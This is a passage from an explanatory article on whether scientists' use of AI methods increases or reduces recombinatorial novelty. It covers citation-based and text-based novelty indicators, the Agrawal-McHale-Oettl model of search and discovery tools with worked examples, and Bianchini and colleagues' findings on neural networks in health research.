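# Does adopting AI methods in science increase or reduce recombinatorial novelty?

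## What recombinatorial novelty is and how it is counted

Recombinatorial novelty is the degree to which research combines existing knowledge in ways that are new or rare. Economists and sociologists of science measure it, mostly from papers' reference lists, to learn how factors such as team size, funders' rules and new instruments affect originality. They have recently begun to study artificial intelligence (AI) as another factor. Some studies find that scientists who adopt AI methods make more new combinations than their colleagues, and others find that they make fewer. The disagreement comes partly from differences in how researchers count combinations.

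The idea that novelty comes from recombination is much older than attempts to count it. Joseph Schumpeter used it in the 1930s to explain business cycles. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter wrote in 1982 that novelty of any sort is largely a "recombination of conceptual and physical materials that were previously in existence". Martin Weitzman built a theory of economic growth on it in 1998, in which pairs of old ideas combine to yield new ones. Lee Fleming made it countable in 2001 by treating the technology subclass codes on each patent as the components of an invention. A patent counted as a new combination if no earlier patent had brought together the same set of codes. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan applied this approach to scientific papers in *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2016).

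Anatomists who want to follow a nerve cell through a block of brain tissue need a long series of images of very thin slices. When people cut and photograph the slices by hand, some get lost and others come out distorted. In 2004 Denk and Horstmann put an ultramicrotome, which cuts such slices, inside the chamber of a scanning electron microscope. The microscope scans the face of the block, the blade removes a slice, and the microscope scans the fresh face, so the images line up without further work. Laboratories already used both machines, but the combination was new. It let researchers trace even the thinnest nerve fibres and revived the hope of mapping the human brain.

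Not every breakthrough comes from a new combination, as Wang and colleagues point out, and many new combinations lead nowhere. A count of new combinations therefore tracks only one route to new knowledge and does not measure the quality of the result.

### Why economists hope AI will help

If knowledge grows by combination, the number of possible ideas should be enormous. Uzzi et al. (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, worked with the 15,613 journals in the Web of Science, a large database of scientific publications. Those journals form about 122 million pairs, and one more journal would add another 15,613. Yet Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in science*, start from evidence by Gordon and by Bloom and co-authors that research productivity keeps falling and new ideas are getting harder to find.

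One explanation is the burden of knowledge, which the economist Benjamin Jones set out in 2009. As knowledge accumulates, researchers have to learn more before reaching the frontier. They respond by specialising, which makes it harder to notice that a result in one field would solve a problem in another. When Uzzi et al. wrote, the Web of Science was adding more than 1.4 million articles a year across 251 fields. Teams are the usual remedy, and they seem to help. Unusual combinations appeared in 49.7% of papers with three or more authors, compared with 36.1% of papers with one author.

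A rival explanation is that researchers find the easy and valuable ideas first, so the ideas that remain are less valuable or harder to find.

AI that reads, sorts and recommends literature helps with the burden of knowledge even if it never proposes a combination itself. If the problem is fishing-out, faster reading within the same field achieves little, and the gain has to come from links between fields that nobody has yet tried. Bianchini and colleagues similarly note that scientists may use AI to cope with the growing knowledge within a field or to join knowledge across fields, and that only data can show which they do. A formal economic model distinguishes AI that finds relevant knowledge from AI that predicts which combinations will be valuable.

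### What "AI methods" means in this literature

Most of the evidence concerns scientists' use of neural networks and other kinds of machine learning as research tools. Neural networks are programs that learn a task from examples by adjusting many internal weights. Scientists may use one to look for signs of cancer in an MRI image, help identify which features of the data drive a prediction, or sharpen a blurred picture.

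To find such papers, Bianchini and colleagues trained a language-processing model on 197,439 abstracts in computer science, mathematics and statistics, and used it to identify 30 terms that occur in the same contexts as "neural network", including "deep learning" and "adversarial perturbations". A paper with any of these terms in its title, abstract or keywords counts as AI adoption. The search returned 260,459 documents for the years 1990 to 2018. These are a small share of science, making up 2.6% of papers in technology and 0.3% in the life sciences in 2018.

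Keyword searches of this kind misclassify some papers. In neuroscience, "neural network" may refer to a network of biological neurons. When Bianchini and colleagues removed neuroscience from their sample of health papers, the number of neural-network articles fell by almost half, though their results held. A paper may also discuss AI without using it, so Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, use a classifier built on language models as a second filter to remove such papers.

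Language models like those behind chatbots appear only late in these data. Bianchini and colleagues' sample ends in 2018, before such models were in general use. Ding and colleagues' sample runs to 2024, and they describe language models as a recent extension of AI's role to reviewing literature, writing code, drafting manuscripts and suggesting hypotheses. A scientist who uses a model for any of these tasks need not mention it in the abstract, and a keyword search misses the paper if the abstract leaves it out.

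### Four ways of counting

A novelty indicator is a number that stands in for a paper's novelty, and calculating it requires something observable to represent a piece of knowledge. The three most common indicators use the journals in a paper's reference list. A paper that cites both a materials science journal and a neuroscience journal has presumably drawn on both fields.

The indicator of Wang and colleagues looks for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. They list all the journals a paper cites, form every pair, and check each pair against the literature back to 1980. They then weight each new pair by its recombinant distance, that is, by how dissimilar the two journals are. For this they look at the company each journal kept over the preceding three years, recording how often papers cited it alongside every other journal. That gives each journal a row of numbers,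 and the cosine of the angle between two rows is close to 1 when the journals keep the same company and 0 when they share none. The paper's score is the sum over its new pairs:

$$\text{Novelty} = \sum_{\text{new pairs } (i,j)} \left(1 - \cos_{ij}\right)$$

Their example has five journals. No paper has cited the first two together, but papers have cited the first journal 3 times with the third and 5 times with the fifth, and the second journal 6 times with the third, 2 times with the fourth and 3 times with the fifth. The cosine similarity of the first two journals is (3 × 6 + 5 × 3) / (√34 × √49), or about 0.81, so this new pair adds only 0.19 to a paper's score. A new pair would add 1 if its two journals had never been cited with any of the same journals.

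Denk and Horstmann's microscope paper cites 19 indexed journals, which make 171 pairs. Nine of the pairs were new, and the paper scored 8.99 out of a possible 9, enough to put it in the top 1% of its field. All nine new pairs combine *Nature Materials* with a journal in neuroscience, cell biology or physiology. A weakness of the measure is that the paper would have scored zero without that one journal in its reference list, even though the microscope would have been just as new.

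Some of the rules are meant to exclude trivial pairs. Wang and colleagues ignore the least cited half of all journals and count a new pair only if another paper reuses it within three years. *Deep Learning in Science* (2020), an early study of neural networks that uses the same type of indicator, requires five reuses. It also adds one to the score and takes the logarithm, which turns Denk and Horstmann's 8.99 into about 2.3 and keeps a few extreme papers from dominating the averages. Even under Wang and colleagues' milder rule, 89% of all papers from 2001 score zero, and more than half of the rest contain a single new pair.

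Uzzi et al. ask a different question: how unusual a pair is, whether or not it is new. For 17.9 million papers they counted how often each pair of journals occurred together in reference lists. They then had a computer shuffle the citation links between papers at random, while every paper kept its number of references and citations and their spread over the years. Repeated shuffles show how often a pair would turn up by chance. The score for a pair is

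$$z = \frac{F_{\text{obs}} - F_{\text{exp}}}{\sigma}$$

where F_obs is the observed count, F_exp the average count over the shuffles and σ the standard deviation of those counts. *Co-citations in context* (2019), which applies the same formula, averages over 1,000 simulations per data set. A negative z marks an atypical pair. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z of 21.55 with *Experientia* and of −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

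Each paper thus has a distribution of z-scores, which Uzzi et al. reduce to two numbers. The median describes how conventional the bulk of the references is, and the 10th percentile describes the paper's more unusual pairs. Most papers are very conventional. Half of all papers in the 1980s had a median above 69, and only about 41% had a 10th percentile below zero. Interdisciplinary pairs are not necessarily atypical either, since only 40.1% of those in the 1990s had a negative score.

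Shuffling the citations of an entire database takes a lot of computing. Lee, Walsh and Wang (2014), in *Creativity in scientific teams*, replace it with a formula. For journals i and j in a given year,

$$\text{Commonness}_{ij} = \frac{N_{ij} \times N}{N_i \times N_j}$$

Here N_ij is the number of times the two journals occur as a pair in reference lists, N is the number of all pairs that year, and N_i and N_j are the numbers of pairs that include each journal. Commonness is the ratio of observed to expected pairs. Suppose a year's reference lists contain 1,000,000 pairs, of which 10,000 include one journal, 5,000 include another, and 20 include both. The expected number is 10,000 × 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 50, so commonness is 20 / 50 = 0.4, meaning the pair occurs 40% as often as expected.

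Lee and colleagues score a paper by taking the 10th percentile of the commonness values of all its pairs, then taking minus the natural logarithm of that value, so that rarer combinations score higher. A 10th-percentile value of 0.4 gives a score of 0.92. They prefer the 10th percentile to the minimum because it is less noisy, but it protects less against noise when the reference list is short. Each reference in a list of n appears in 2/n of the pairs. In a list of twenty that is 10%, so in a short list a single reference to a remote journal can still set the score.

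If the shuffling ignored the years in which the cited works appeared, commonness and the z-score would have the same expected counts. *Novelpy* (2022), which presents a software package for computing these indicators, states that the two indicators would then be equal, but their scores would still be on different scales because commonness is a ratio and the z-score is a standardised difference. Commonness needs data from only one year, whereas the first-time-pair indicator needs three years of later papers to check for reuse, which is a drawback when studying a technology that changes as fast as AI. Ding and colleagues chose commonness for their study of AI, partly because its scores are less skewed than z-scores.

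The fourth indicator drops references and looks at the words. Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2023), in *Beyond Citations*, use language processing to detect where new ideas first occur in the text of papers and who takes them up afterwards. In the version that Ding and colleagues use, under the name object novelty, the raw material is the noun phrases in titles and abstracts:

$$\text{Object novelty} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the paper introduces a phrase that a later paper reuses} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

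Text-based measures of novelty look for phrases such as "serial block-face scanning electron microscopy", the name Denk and Horstmann gave their method. Arts and colleagues tested their methods on papers that had won Nobel Prizes, which ought to contain influential new ideas, and on literature reviews, which ought to contain few. *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025) lists earlier attempts to measure novelty, such as the average age of a paper's medical index terms, and instead uses language models to read full papers.

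Some indicators count new phrases, while others count new pairs of cited journals. A paper may join two distant fields entirely in familiar words, or coin a term while citing the usual journals, so AI could raise one indicator and lower the other. The journal-based indicators also depend on the reference set, meaning the cited journals included in the calculation. A recurring dispute is whether a medical paper should count as more novel for citing the computer science journal its method came from.

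Ai, Steinberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Triadic Novelty* that many metrics conflate novelty with popularity. The reuse conditions are open to this criticism because they give no credit to a pair or phrase that nobody picks up, however original it was. Defenders can reply that without such a condition the indicators would count many accidents and typing errors as novel. Commonness and the z-score have no reuse condition, so they give full credit to an odd pairing even if nobody repeats it.

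### Novelty, impact and late recognition

A paper's impact is how much later research uses it, and researchers nearly always measure it by citations. Impact and novelty respond to different causes, so a much-cited paper is not necessarily a novel one. Lee and colleagues combined their indicator of novelty with a survey of American scientists about the projects behind 1,493 papers. As teams grew, novelty first rose and then fell, while the chance of a paper being among the 1% most cited kept rising. Extra authors seem to help spread a result even after they stop adding to its originality.

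Novelty and impact are still related. Uzzi et al. defined a hit as a paper in the top 5% by citations after eight years. Papers with a highly conventional core and a few atypical pairs became hits 9.11% of the time. The rate was 5.33% for papers with atypical pairs but no such core, barely above the background rate of 5%, and 2.05% for papers with neither.

The most detailed evidence on how novel papers are cited comes from Wang and colleagues, who followed research articles published in 2001 for 14 years. They called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its subject category, and moderately novel if it had at least one new pair but a lower score. They compared both groups with papers that had no new pairs, controlling for field, number of references, number of authors and international collaboration. Highly novel papers received 12% more citations on average, and their odds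 of being among the 1% most cited papers in their category were 40% higher. Their odds of being among the least cited 10%, rather than in the middle, were also 17% higher.

Highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be top cited over windows of less than three years, but more likely from the fourth year on, and their lead grew with time. Moderately novel papers needed at least nine years to show a significant advantage. Denk and Horstmann's article, published in 2004, did not reach the top 1% by citations in biology until 2012.

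Highly novel papers gain recognition late partly because of where their citations come from. In their home field, they were no more likely than ordinary papers to be top cited, but in other fields their odds were 62% higher. Work takes longer to become known outside its own field, so these citations arrive later. Wang and colleagues also suspect resistance from established ways of thinking, which would explain the weak reception in the home field. Highly novel papers appeared in journals with impact factors 18% lower than those of comparable papers, but this doesn't fully explain the delay, because those published in high-impact journals also gained recognition late.

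These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues had no independent measure of each paper's initial quality. They argue that quality alone could hardly produce the pattern, since poor work would not end up highly cited and good work would not start so slowly. Several of the findings did not hold in the social sciences and humanities, where the database covers the literature poorly. The delay seems well supported for the natural sciences and engineering, and it complicates any verdict on AI, because highly novel papers and dull ones can both be expected to have low citation counts in the first two or three years after publication.

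## The search-and-discovery model of how AI could produce new combinations

The burden of knowledge and fishing-out require different kinds of help, and *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2018) models them separately. It starts from the knowledge production function of Paul Romer and Charles Jones, a standard tool of growth economics in which the number of new ideas depends on the number of researchers and the amount of existing knowledge. That function leaves out how old knowledge turns into new, so the paper adds a step in which researchers combine the pieces they know. In this model, AI can help researchers reach more pieces or pick better combinations.

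### Search tools and discovery tools

A search tool predicts which existing knowledge a researcher will find relevant, usually from a few search terms. Such tools matter when a literature grows faster than anyone can read it. The stock of scientific papers grows by an estimated 8–9% a year, doubling every eight or nine years. One example in the 2018 paper is Metaα, which picks out relevant papers and traces how ideas develop. The Chan-Zuckerberg Foundation had bought it and planned to offer it free to researchers. BenchSci, a narrower tool, helps scientists choose antibodies by extracting reports of how well particular ones work in experiments. These reports are scattered through millions of papers in no standard form.

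A discovery tool predicts which combinations of available knowledge will be valuable, which is useful when there are too many to try. Atomwise uses deep learning (neural networks with many layers) to predict which molecules might become safe and effective drugs. Deep Genomics predicts what happens inside a cell when its DNA changes, which helps researchers choose treatments to test. A biologist could use search and discovery tools in one project, with BenchSci helping to choose an antibody for an experiment and Atomwise suggesting molecules to try in it.

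In 2018, AI tools for search and for discovery were separate products. A chatbot that summarises a literature and then proposes a hypothesis does both jobs, so the distinction now applies better to uses of AI than to products. It still matters because each use changes a different parameter of the model.

### From knowledge to discoveries

Let A be the number of pieces of knowledge in the world. One researcher can reach $A^{\phi}$ of them, with φ between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5 and A is 100, the researcher can reach 10 pieces, or 10% of the total. If A grows to 10,000, the researcher can reach 100 pieces, or 1% of the total. This shrinking share represents the burden of knowledge. The parameter φ covers both what people know and what they can find when they need it, so a better search tool raises it.

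The researcher then combines the pieces. Any piece can be in a combination or out of it, so each additional piece doubles the number of possible combinations:

$$Z = 2^{A^{\phi}}$$

Ten pieces of knowledge give 1,024 combinations, twenty give more than a million, and thirty give more than a billion. These totals include single pieces and the empty set, which are not really combinations, but Agrawal and colleagues ignore this because their share of the total becomes negligible as knowledge grows.

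Most combinations are worthless, and researchers have already found many of the useful ones. The model therefore needs a rule for turning possible combinations into discoveries. For one researcher in one period, the rule is

$$\dot{A}_i = \beta\,\frac{Z^{\theta}-1}{\theta}$$

The left-hand side is the number of discoveries, and β scales it up or down. The parameter θ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly discoveries respond to additional combinations. If θ is 1, every extra combination adds equally to output. At lower values, each extra combination adds less than the one before. As θ approaches 0, the top and bottom of the fraction both approach 0, and L'Hôpital's rule (a standard method for such cases) gives the limit

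$$\dot{A}_i = \beta \ln Z = \beta \ln(2)\, A^{\phi}$$

Discoveries then rise only in proportion to the pieces a researcher can reach, even though the number of combinations doubles with every piece.

Agrawal and colleagues call θ the fishing-out/complexity parameter. It depends partly on what nature allows, which no tool can change, and partly on how hard it is to tell useful combinations from useless ones, which AI can make easier. It also depends on the path research has taken, so a tool that steers researchers away from dead ends may also raise it.

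θ is easier to picture using an idea from the biologist Stuart Kauffman. Each combination is represented as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every piece it includes. With ten pieces, a researcher who starts from a combination that works and changes one entry at a time has ten neighbours to try. The number of neighbours grows in line with knowledge, just as output does when θ is 0. A higher θ corresponds to exploring more of the other 1,013 combinations. That is difficult on what Kauffman called "rugged" landscapes, where the value of each piece depends on many of the others, so trying one combination reveals little about the next. Agrawal and colleagues expect deep learning to help most there, because it can find complicated patterns in data with many variables.

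The last step adds up the work of L researchers. Some of them will make the same discoveries, so the model uses $L^{\lambda}$ in place of L, with λ between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, for example, 100 researchers produce as much as 10 would without duplication. The complete function is

$$\dot{A} = \beta L^{\lambda}\,\frac{\left(2^{A^{\phi}}\right)^{\theta}-1}{\theta}$$

### What each kind of tool adds

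In this example, A = 100, β = 1 and there is one researcher. With φ = 0.5 and θ = 0.1, the researcher reaches 10 pieces, which form 1,024 combinations. Raising 1,024 to the power 0.1 gives 2, so the researcher makes (2 − 1) / 0.1 = 10 discoveries. The other rows show what happens when AI raises φ, θ or both.

| Tool | φ | θ | Pieces reached | Possible combinations | Discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
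| None | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 | 1,024 | 10 |
| Search | 0.6 | 0.1 | 15.8 | about 59,000 | 20 |
| Discovery | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10 | 1,024 | 15 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.2 | 15.8 | about 59,000 | 40 |

Better search adds 10 discoveries and better prediction adds 5, but together they add 30, because a tool that predicts good combinations is more useful to someone who has more pieces to combine. Doubling β, by contrast, doubles output whatever the other values are.

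The numbers are only illustrative. They don't establish that search tools matter more than discovery tools, because there is no reason to expect a real tool to change φ and θ by the same amount. The direction of the effects is more secure. Agrawal and colleagues show that a higher θ raises output as long as the stock of knowledge exceeds a threshold, which is about 208 pieces when φ = 0.5 and θ = 0.1. This condition is stricter than necessary, and output rises in the example even with only 100 pieces. If x stands for θ ln(2) $A^{\phi}$, the effect of θ has the same sign as (x − 1)eˣ + 1, which is positive for every x above 0.

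Two researchers with no knowledge in common can together draw on 20 pieces, which form more than a million combinations. With θ = 0.1 they make 30 discoveries as a team and 20 apart. With θ = 0.2 they make 75 as a team and 30 apart. In the limit where θ is 0, they make about 14 either way. Better discovery tools should therefore increase the gain from collaboration between people with different knowledge. The gain shrinks if their knowledge overlaps, and an extended version of the model includes a parameter for overlap.

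### Growth in the long run

Search and discovery tools differ more sharply over the long run. Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ falls towards 0 as knowledge accumulates, because the number of combinations grows so fast that it eventually overwhelms any tool. The production function then approaches

$$\dot{A} = \beta \ln(2)\, L^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

This has the same form as the function of Romer and Jones, so results that Jones derived in 1995 carry over. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, which is proportional to $L^{\lambda}/A^{1-\phi}$. For the rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of this fraction must grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at rate n and knowledge at rate g, the top grows at λn and the bottom at (1 − φ)g, so

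$$g = \frac{\lambda n}{1-\phi}$$

Suppose λ is 1 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year. Knowledge then grows by 2% a year if φ is 0.5 and by 2.5% if φ is 0.6. A lasting improvement in search therefore raises the growth rate permanently.

The parameter β does not appear in the formula, so a rise in β speeds up discovery only for a while. Growth then returns to its old rate, but the economy has more knowledge than it would otherwise have had. When φ is 0.5, for example, doubling β eventually makes the stock of knowledge four times as large as it would have been. A rise in θ also affects growth only temporarily if θ later fades to 0, although the economy still gains extra knowledge.

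The result for θ depends entirely on the assumption that θ fades. If θ stays above 0, growth eventually accelerates without limit. For a single researcher with φ = 0.5 and θ fixed at 0.1, knowledge grows by 10% per period when A is 100. The rate falls to about 7.4% when A is near 530, then rises, and knowledge more than doubles each period by the time A reaches 10,000. Agrawal and colleagues chose the fading version partly because unbounded growth would be incompatible with any reasonable growth model. In their later work, they describe the restriction to steady growth as a "disciplining device".

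This assumption is sensible for modelling, but it is not evidence about AI. One defence of it is that each new piece of knowledge doubles the number of possible combinations, and no realistic improvement in computing could keep up with that forever. But research also improves the AI tools themselves, and nothing in the model makes θ rise as knowledge grows. A series of better tools could keep the economy in transition for a long time, and discovery tools matter a great deal during a transition. The conclusion that search tools raise long-run growth while discovery tools do not is therefore much weaker than the formula implies.

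### Choosing what to test

In the 2018 model, a valuable combination adds to knowledge as soon as someone finds it. In practice researchers have to test it, and tests of drugs or materials can be slow and expensive. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, modelled this testing stage. They also modelled researchers as combining parts of a design instead of ideas, because the uses of AI that they saw in science looked more like searches through fixed "design spaces". They write that a focus on combining ideas might be appropriate if AI came close to human-like general intelligence. One example of a design space is all the molecules that chemists could build from a given set of parts. With N parts, each either in the molecule or not, there are $2^N$ possible designs, so the arithmetic is the same as before.

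An AI system estimates each design's probability of success. Researchers rank the designs by these estimates and test them from the top down until one works. Suppose exactly one of 100 designs works. Testing them in random order takes (100 + 1) / 2 = 50.5 tests on average to find it. If the AI ranks the working design in the top ten, with each of those positions equally likely, finding it takes (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5 tests on average, so the ranking saves 45 tests even if the AI can't tell which of the ten works.

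In real searches, it's possible that no candidate works, so researchers also have to decide when to give up. In the model, they continue as long as the next candidate's probability of success, multiplied by the value of a success, at least covers the cost of a test. Suppose a success is worth 1, a test costs 0.05, and the best candidates, based on theory and intuition, have success probabilities of 10%, 8%, 6% and 4%. Researchers will test up to three. Their chance of a success is 1 − 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.94, or about 22%, and they run 2.7 tests on average because they stop if an early one succeeds. Their expected profit is 0.222 − 0.05 × 2.73, or about 0.09.

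Now an AI separates good candidates from bad ones more sharply, so the best candidates have success probabilities of 30%, 12% and 4%. Researchers test up to two. Their chance of success rises to 38%, the average number of tests falls to 1.7, and expected profit rises to about 0.30. Agrawal and colleagues call this "better, faster, cheaper" innovation, and they work out when all three improvements occur together. Better predictions can also make more candidates worth testing, and then a search may take longer even though it is more likely to succeed.

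In *Superhuman Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2022) argue that whether AI raises or lowers the demand for tests depends on the type of innovation. A company that needs one drug for one disease can stop testing once it finds one, so a better ranking of candidates tends to reduce the number of tests. For a company that can sell every success, AI may lengthen the list of candidates worth testing.

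### Why testing limits the gain

Suppose a laboratory can run 55 tests a year on problems like the one with 100 candidates. It solves about one problem a year if it tests candidates in random order, and ten if an AI puts the good candidate in the top ten. Having the AI rank candidates for more problems would not produce an eleventh solution, because the laboratory has no tests left to run. A perfect AI would need one test per problem and allow 55 solutions a year. Solving more than that would require more tests or faster ones.

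The speed of tests also affects how researchers should organise them. Testing one candidate at a time lets them stop after a success, while testing several at once saves time. If exactly one of ten candidates is good, testing them in turn takes 5.5 tests on average, compared with ten if all are tested together. If each test takes three years, as some drug trials do, testing in turn takes 16.5 years on average instead of three, so it makes sense to pay for the extra tests. If each test takes a day, testing in turn saves 4.5 tests on average and adds only a few days.

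Agrawal and colleagues conclude that two systems make sense: slow tests run in parallel, or fast tests run in sequence. Better predictions may make the fast system worth building, but laboratories must first reorganise and invest in equipment, and they can get stuck with the slow one. Governments have begun to pay for "self-driving labs", in which an AI proposes a candidate, a robot tests it, and the AI learns from the result before proposing another. In April 2023, Canada announced one of its largest-ever federal research grants for such labs.

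Better predictions also make testing equipment more valuable, and every test, whether it succeeds or fails, provides data for better predictions. But much of this data goes unused because journals prefer successes and scientists have little reason to publish failures, which often remain in laboratory notebooks.

Slow later stages have a similar effect. In *Superhuman Science*, candidates pass through several rounds of screening, and researchers can drop them after each round. If a later round is expensive or separates good candidates from bad ones poorly, fewer candidates are worth starting on and the return to better predictions falls. Agrawal and colleagues note that Moderna used AI to find the best mRNA sequence for its COVID-19 vaccine by 13 January 2020, two days after the Chinese authorities posted the virus's genome. The clinical trials, however, took most of the rest of the year.

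Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, extend this argument to the whole research process. They write scientific productivity as a product of four factors:

$$\omega = \alpha \times \beta \times \gamma \times \delta$$

α stands for productivity in finding questions, β in generating ideas, γ in choosing designs and δ in testing. β had a different meaning in 2018. If γ is the chance that a test succeeds and δ is the number of tests a scientist can run in a given time, a success takes 1/γ tests on average. A low value of any factor lowers the total.

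However, a multiplicative formula understates the effect of a bottleneck, because doubling γ doubles the product no matter how small δ is. When stages follow one another in time, the gains are smaller. If a drug takes 10 months to design and 50 months to put through trials, a tenfold faster design stage shortens the project from 60 months to 51, and a company that runs one project after another completes only about 18% more of them. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) built a model of the whole economy in which the slowest tasks hold back the rest. Agrawal and colleagues report that, in this model, automation puts output only 4% above its previous path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. Agrawal and colleagues' discussion of bottlenecks fits this kind of model better than it fits their own formula.

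### Valuable combinations and distant ones

The 2018 function counts a combination of two results from the same subfield as much as a combination of materials science with neuroscience. Because the model has no term for recombinant distance, its count of discoveries does not measure recombinatorial novelty, and it does not predict whether novelty rises when scientists adopt AI.

Suppose a search tool lets a researcher reach 16 pieces of knowledge instead of 10. The number of possible pairs rises from 45 to 120. If the six additional pieces come from the researcher's own field, all 75 new pairs lie within that field. If they come from another field, 60 of the new pairs link the two fields. The value of φ and the predicted number of discoveries are the same in both cases. Which case applies would depend on what the researcher searches for and how the tool ranks the results.

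AI could increase the number of distant combinations while reducing their share of all discoveries. Suppose that scientists make 10 discoveries without AI, 3 of which join distant fields, and 20 with AI, 4 of which do. The share of distant combinations falls from 30% to 20%, so a study that compares the average novelty of papers with and without AI would find a decline, even though the total number of distant combinations rose.

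For discovery tools, the later work contains forces that pull in both directions. Agrawal and colleagues extend their model to candidates with different payoffs, using a result that Martin Weitzman published in 1979. If a success is worth v, a test costs c and the probability of success is q, researchers should test candidates in order of

$$v - \frac{c}{q}$$

Suppose one candidate is worth 10 with a 10% chance of success and another is worth 2 with a 50% chance. Both have an expected value of 1. If each test costs 0.2, their scores are 8 and 1.6, where the score is a candidate's worth minus the test cost divided by its chance of success. Researchers should try the higher-scoring long shot first, since they can still turn to the safer candidate if it fails. Distant combinations are often long shots of this kind, so a researcher who follows this rule would attempt more of them than one who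 picks the candidate most likely to succeed.

Other parts of the same model imply that researchers may stay in familiar areas. Testing a candidate from a poorly explored region improves later predictions, but much of the benefit goes to other researchers who use the data, so each researcher has reason to do too little of it. Agrawal and colleagues suggest public subsidies for exploratory research. Prediction also needs data. They cite three conditions from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a problem to suit AI: a space too large to search exhaustively, a clear objective, and enough real or simulated data to train on. There may be little data on combinations of fields that have not been combined before, so an AI that learns from past successes may be more useful within fields than between them.

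By 2026 Agrawal and colleagues had made the difference between ideas and designs explicit. They see choosing designs as AI's clearest strength and assume that human judgement will remain indispensable for combining ideas, where data are sparse. That assumption is becoming harder to rely on. They mention ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which AI systems scored in the low single digits when it came out in 2025. By the time they finished the paper, the best system had reached 54.2%, close to the 60% that individual people score. They also acknowledge that language models are already impressive at combining ideas. If AI comes to combine ideas as well as it chooses designs, the 2018 model will describe its effects better than the later one.

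A team that uses AI to find an effective molecule has produced a new combination of chemical parts, but journal-based novelty indicators will not detect it if the paper cites the usual journals. AI could therefore produce many more valuable combinations of the kind the model describes without changing the most widely used novelty scores.

To predict novelty, economists have to model how far from existing knowledge researchers work, as Gans does by making that distance a choice. The alternative is to measure the novelty of AI adopters' papers, as Bianchini and colleagues did.

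## The case that AI deepens existing fields instead of joining them

Agrawal and colleagues compare discovery to finding a needle in a haystack. Bianchini and colleagues accept the comparison but point out that science has many haystacks. Knowledge accumulates within each field, which makes the haystacks larger, and new fields add more haystacks.

Bianchini and colleagues conclude that scientists have mostly used neural networks to search within familiar fields instead of combining knowledge across fields. This conclusion concerns how scientists have used the technology so far and leaves open what it could do. They mention several tools that could join fields, such as recommender systems that suggest literature from other disciplines and programs that look for unnoticed links between published findings.

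In 1990, about 70% of neural-network papers in the life sciences appeared in journals that the Web of Science also classes as computer science. By 2018 the share had fallen to about 20%, and the health sciences followed the same path. Neural-network research in medicine began by combining two fields and later became ordinary practice within one of them. This is a sign that the method spread successfully, but it also means that using it joins fields less over time.

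### Neural networks in health research

Bianchini and colleagues tested this directly by comparing the novelty of health papers that use neural networks with that of health papers that don't. They searched for 30 phrases of two or more words, because single words are too ambiguous, and dropped generic phrases such as "supervised learning". "Neural network" occurs 402,996 times in the Web of Science, compared with 24,104 times for "deep learning" and 24 for "adversarial perturbations". The study is therefore about neural networks in general, including the small ones that researchers used long before deep learning became popular.

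The study left out journals that the Web of Science also classes as computer science, so that the remaining papers would use neural networks as a tool instead of studying them. This gave 26,461 papers in about 5,000 health journals and proceedings. The study then downloaded all of the more than one million articles published since 1990 in the 100 journals with the most such papers. The main analysis covers 356,037 papers from 2001 to 2015, of which 4,560 (1.28%) used neural networks. It stops in 2015 so that three years of later papers could be used to check for reuse.

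Bianchini and colleagues use the novelty indicator of Wang and colleagues, but they check whether a pair of journals is new only against the reference lists of the papers they downloaded. A pair therefore counts as new if papers in these health journals had not cited the two together before, even if physicists have done so for years.

The two groups of papers differ in ways that affect novelty. Neural-network papers averaged 46 references and the others 37, and a longer reference list produces more pairs. The neural-network papers also had fewer authors (4.1 against 4.9) and appeared in younger journals with lower impact factors. The regressions control for all of these differences, and for international collaboration, private-sector participation, literature reviews, field and year. The standard errors account for the fact that papers in the same journal may be similar.

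### Results for three sets of journals

Citing the computer science journal where a method was published can create a new journal pair on its own, so Bianchini and colleagues calculated novelty with three sets of references. The widest includes all cited journals. The second excludes computer science journals but still counts pairs such as engineering with molecular biology. The narrowest keeps only journals that belong solely to the health sciences, where a new pair might join neuroscience with psychiatry.

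Many papers score zero, which ordinary regression handles badly, so the main estimates come from a Tobit model. This model assumes that each paper has a hidden score that can be negative, and that negative scores are observed as zero. The table shows these estimates, the raw shares, and two comparisons that match each neural-network paper with similar papers. An asterisk marks estimates that differ significantly from zero at the 5% level.

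| | All journals | Without computer science | Health journals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network papers with a new pair | 36.4% | 32.4% | 21.0% |
| Other papers with a new pair | 30.3% | 29.6% | 23.5% |
| Tobit coefficient for neural networks | +0.044 | −0.031 | −0.186* |
| Match on journal, field and year | +0.054* | +0.026* | −0.005 |
| Match on all control variables | +0.023 | −0.001 | −0.033* |

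In the raw figures, neural-network papers are more likely than others to contain a new pair of journals when all journals are counted, but less likely when only health journals are. The regression coefficients also shift from positive to negative, but only the one for health journals is significant. A separate model of whether a paper has any new pair shows the same pattern. For a typical paper, using neural networks lowers the probability of a new pair of health journals by 3.1 percentage points.

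Bianchini and colleagues overstate the practical difference when they read the coefficient of −0.186 as an 18.6% fall in novelty, because the coefficient applies to the hidden score. Only about 23% of papers in the health-only set score above zero, so the average effect on observed scores is roughly 0.23 × −0.186, or about −0.04. This is close to the −0.033 from matching on all control variables.

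The findings did not change under a stricter definition of AI adoption. Bianchini and colleagues removed every paper whose only matching search terms were "neural network" or "neural networks", which may refer to biology, and kept those with phrases such as "convolutional neural network". This cut the number of neural-network papers by more than 70%.

### Fewer new links within medicine

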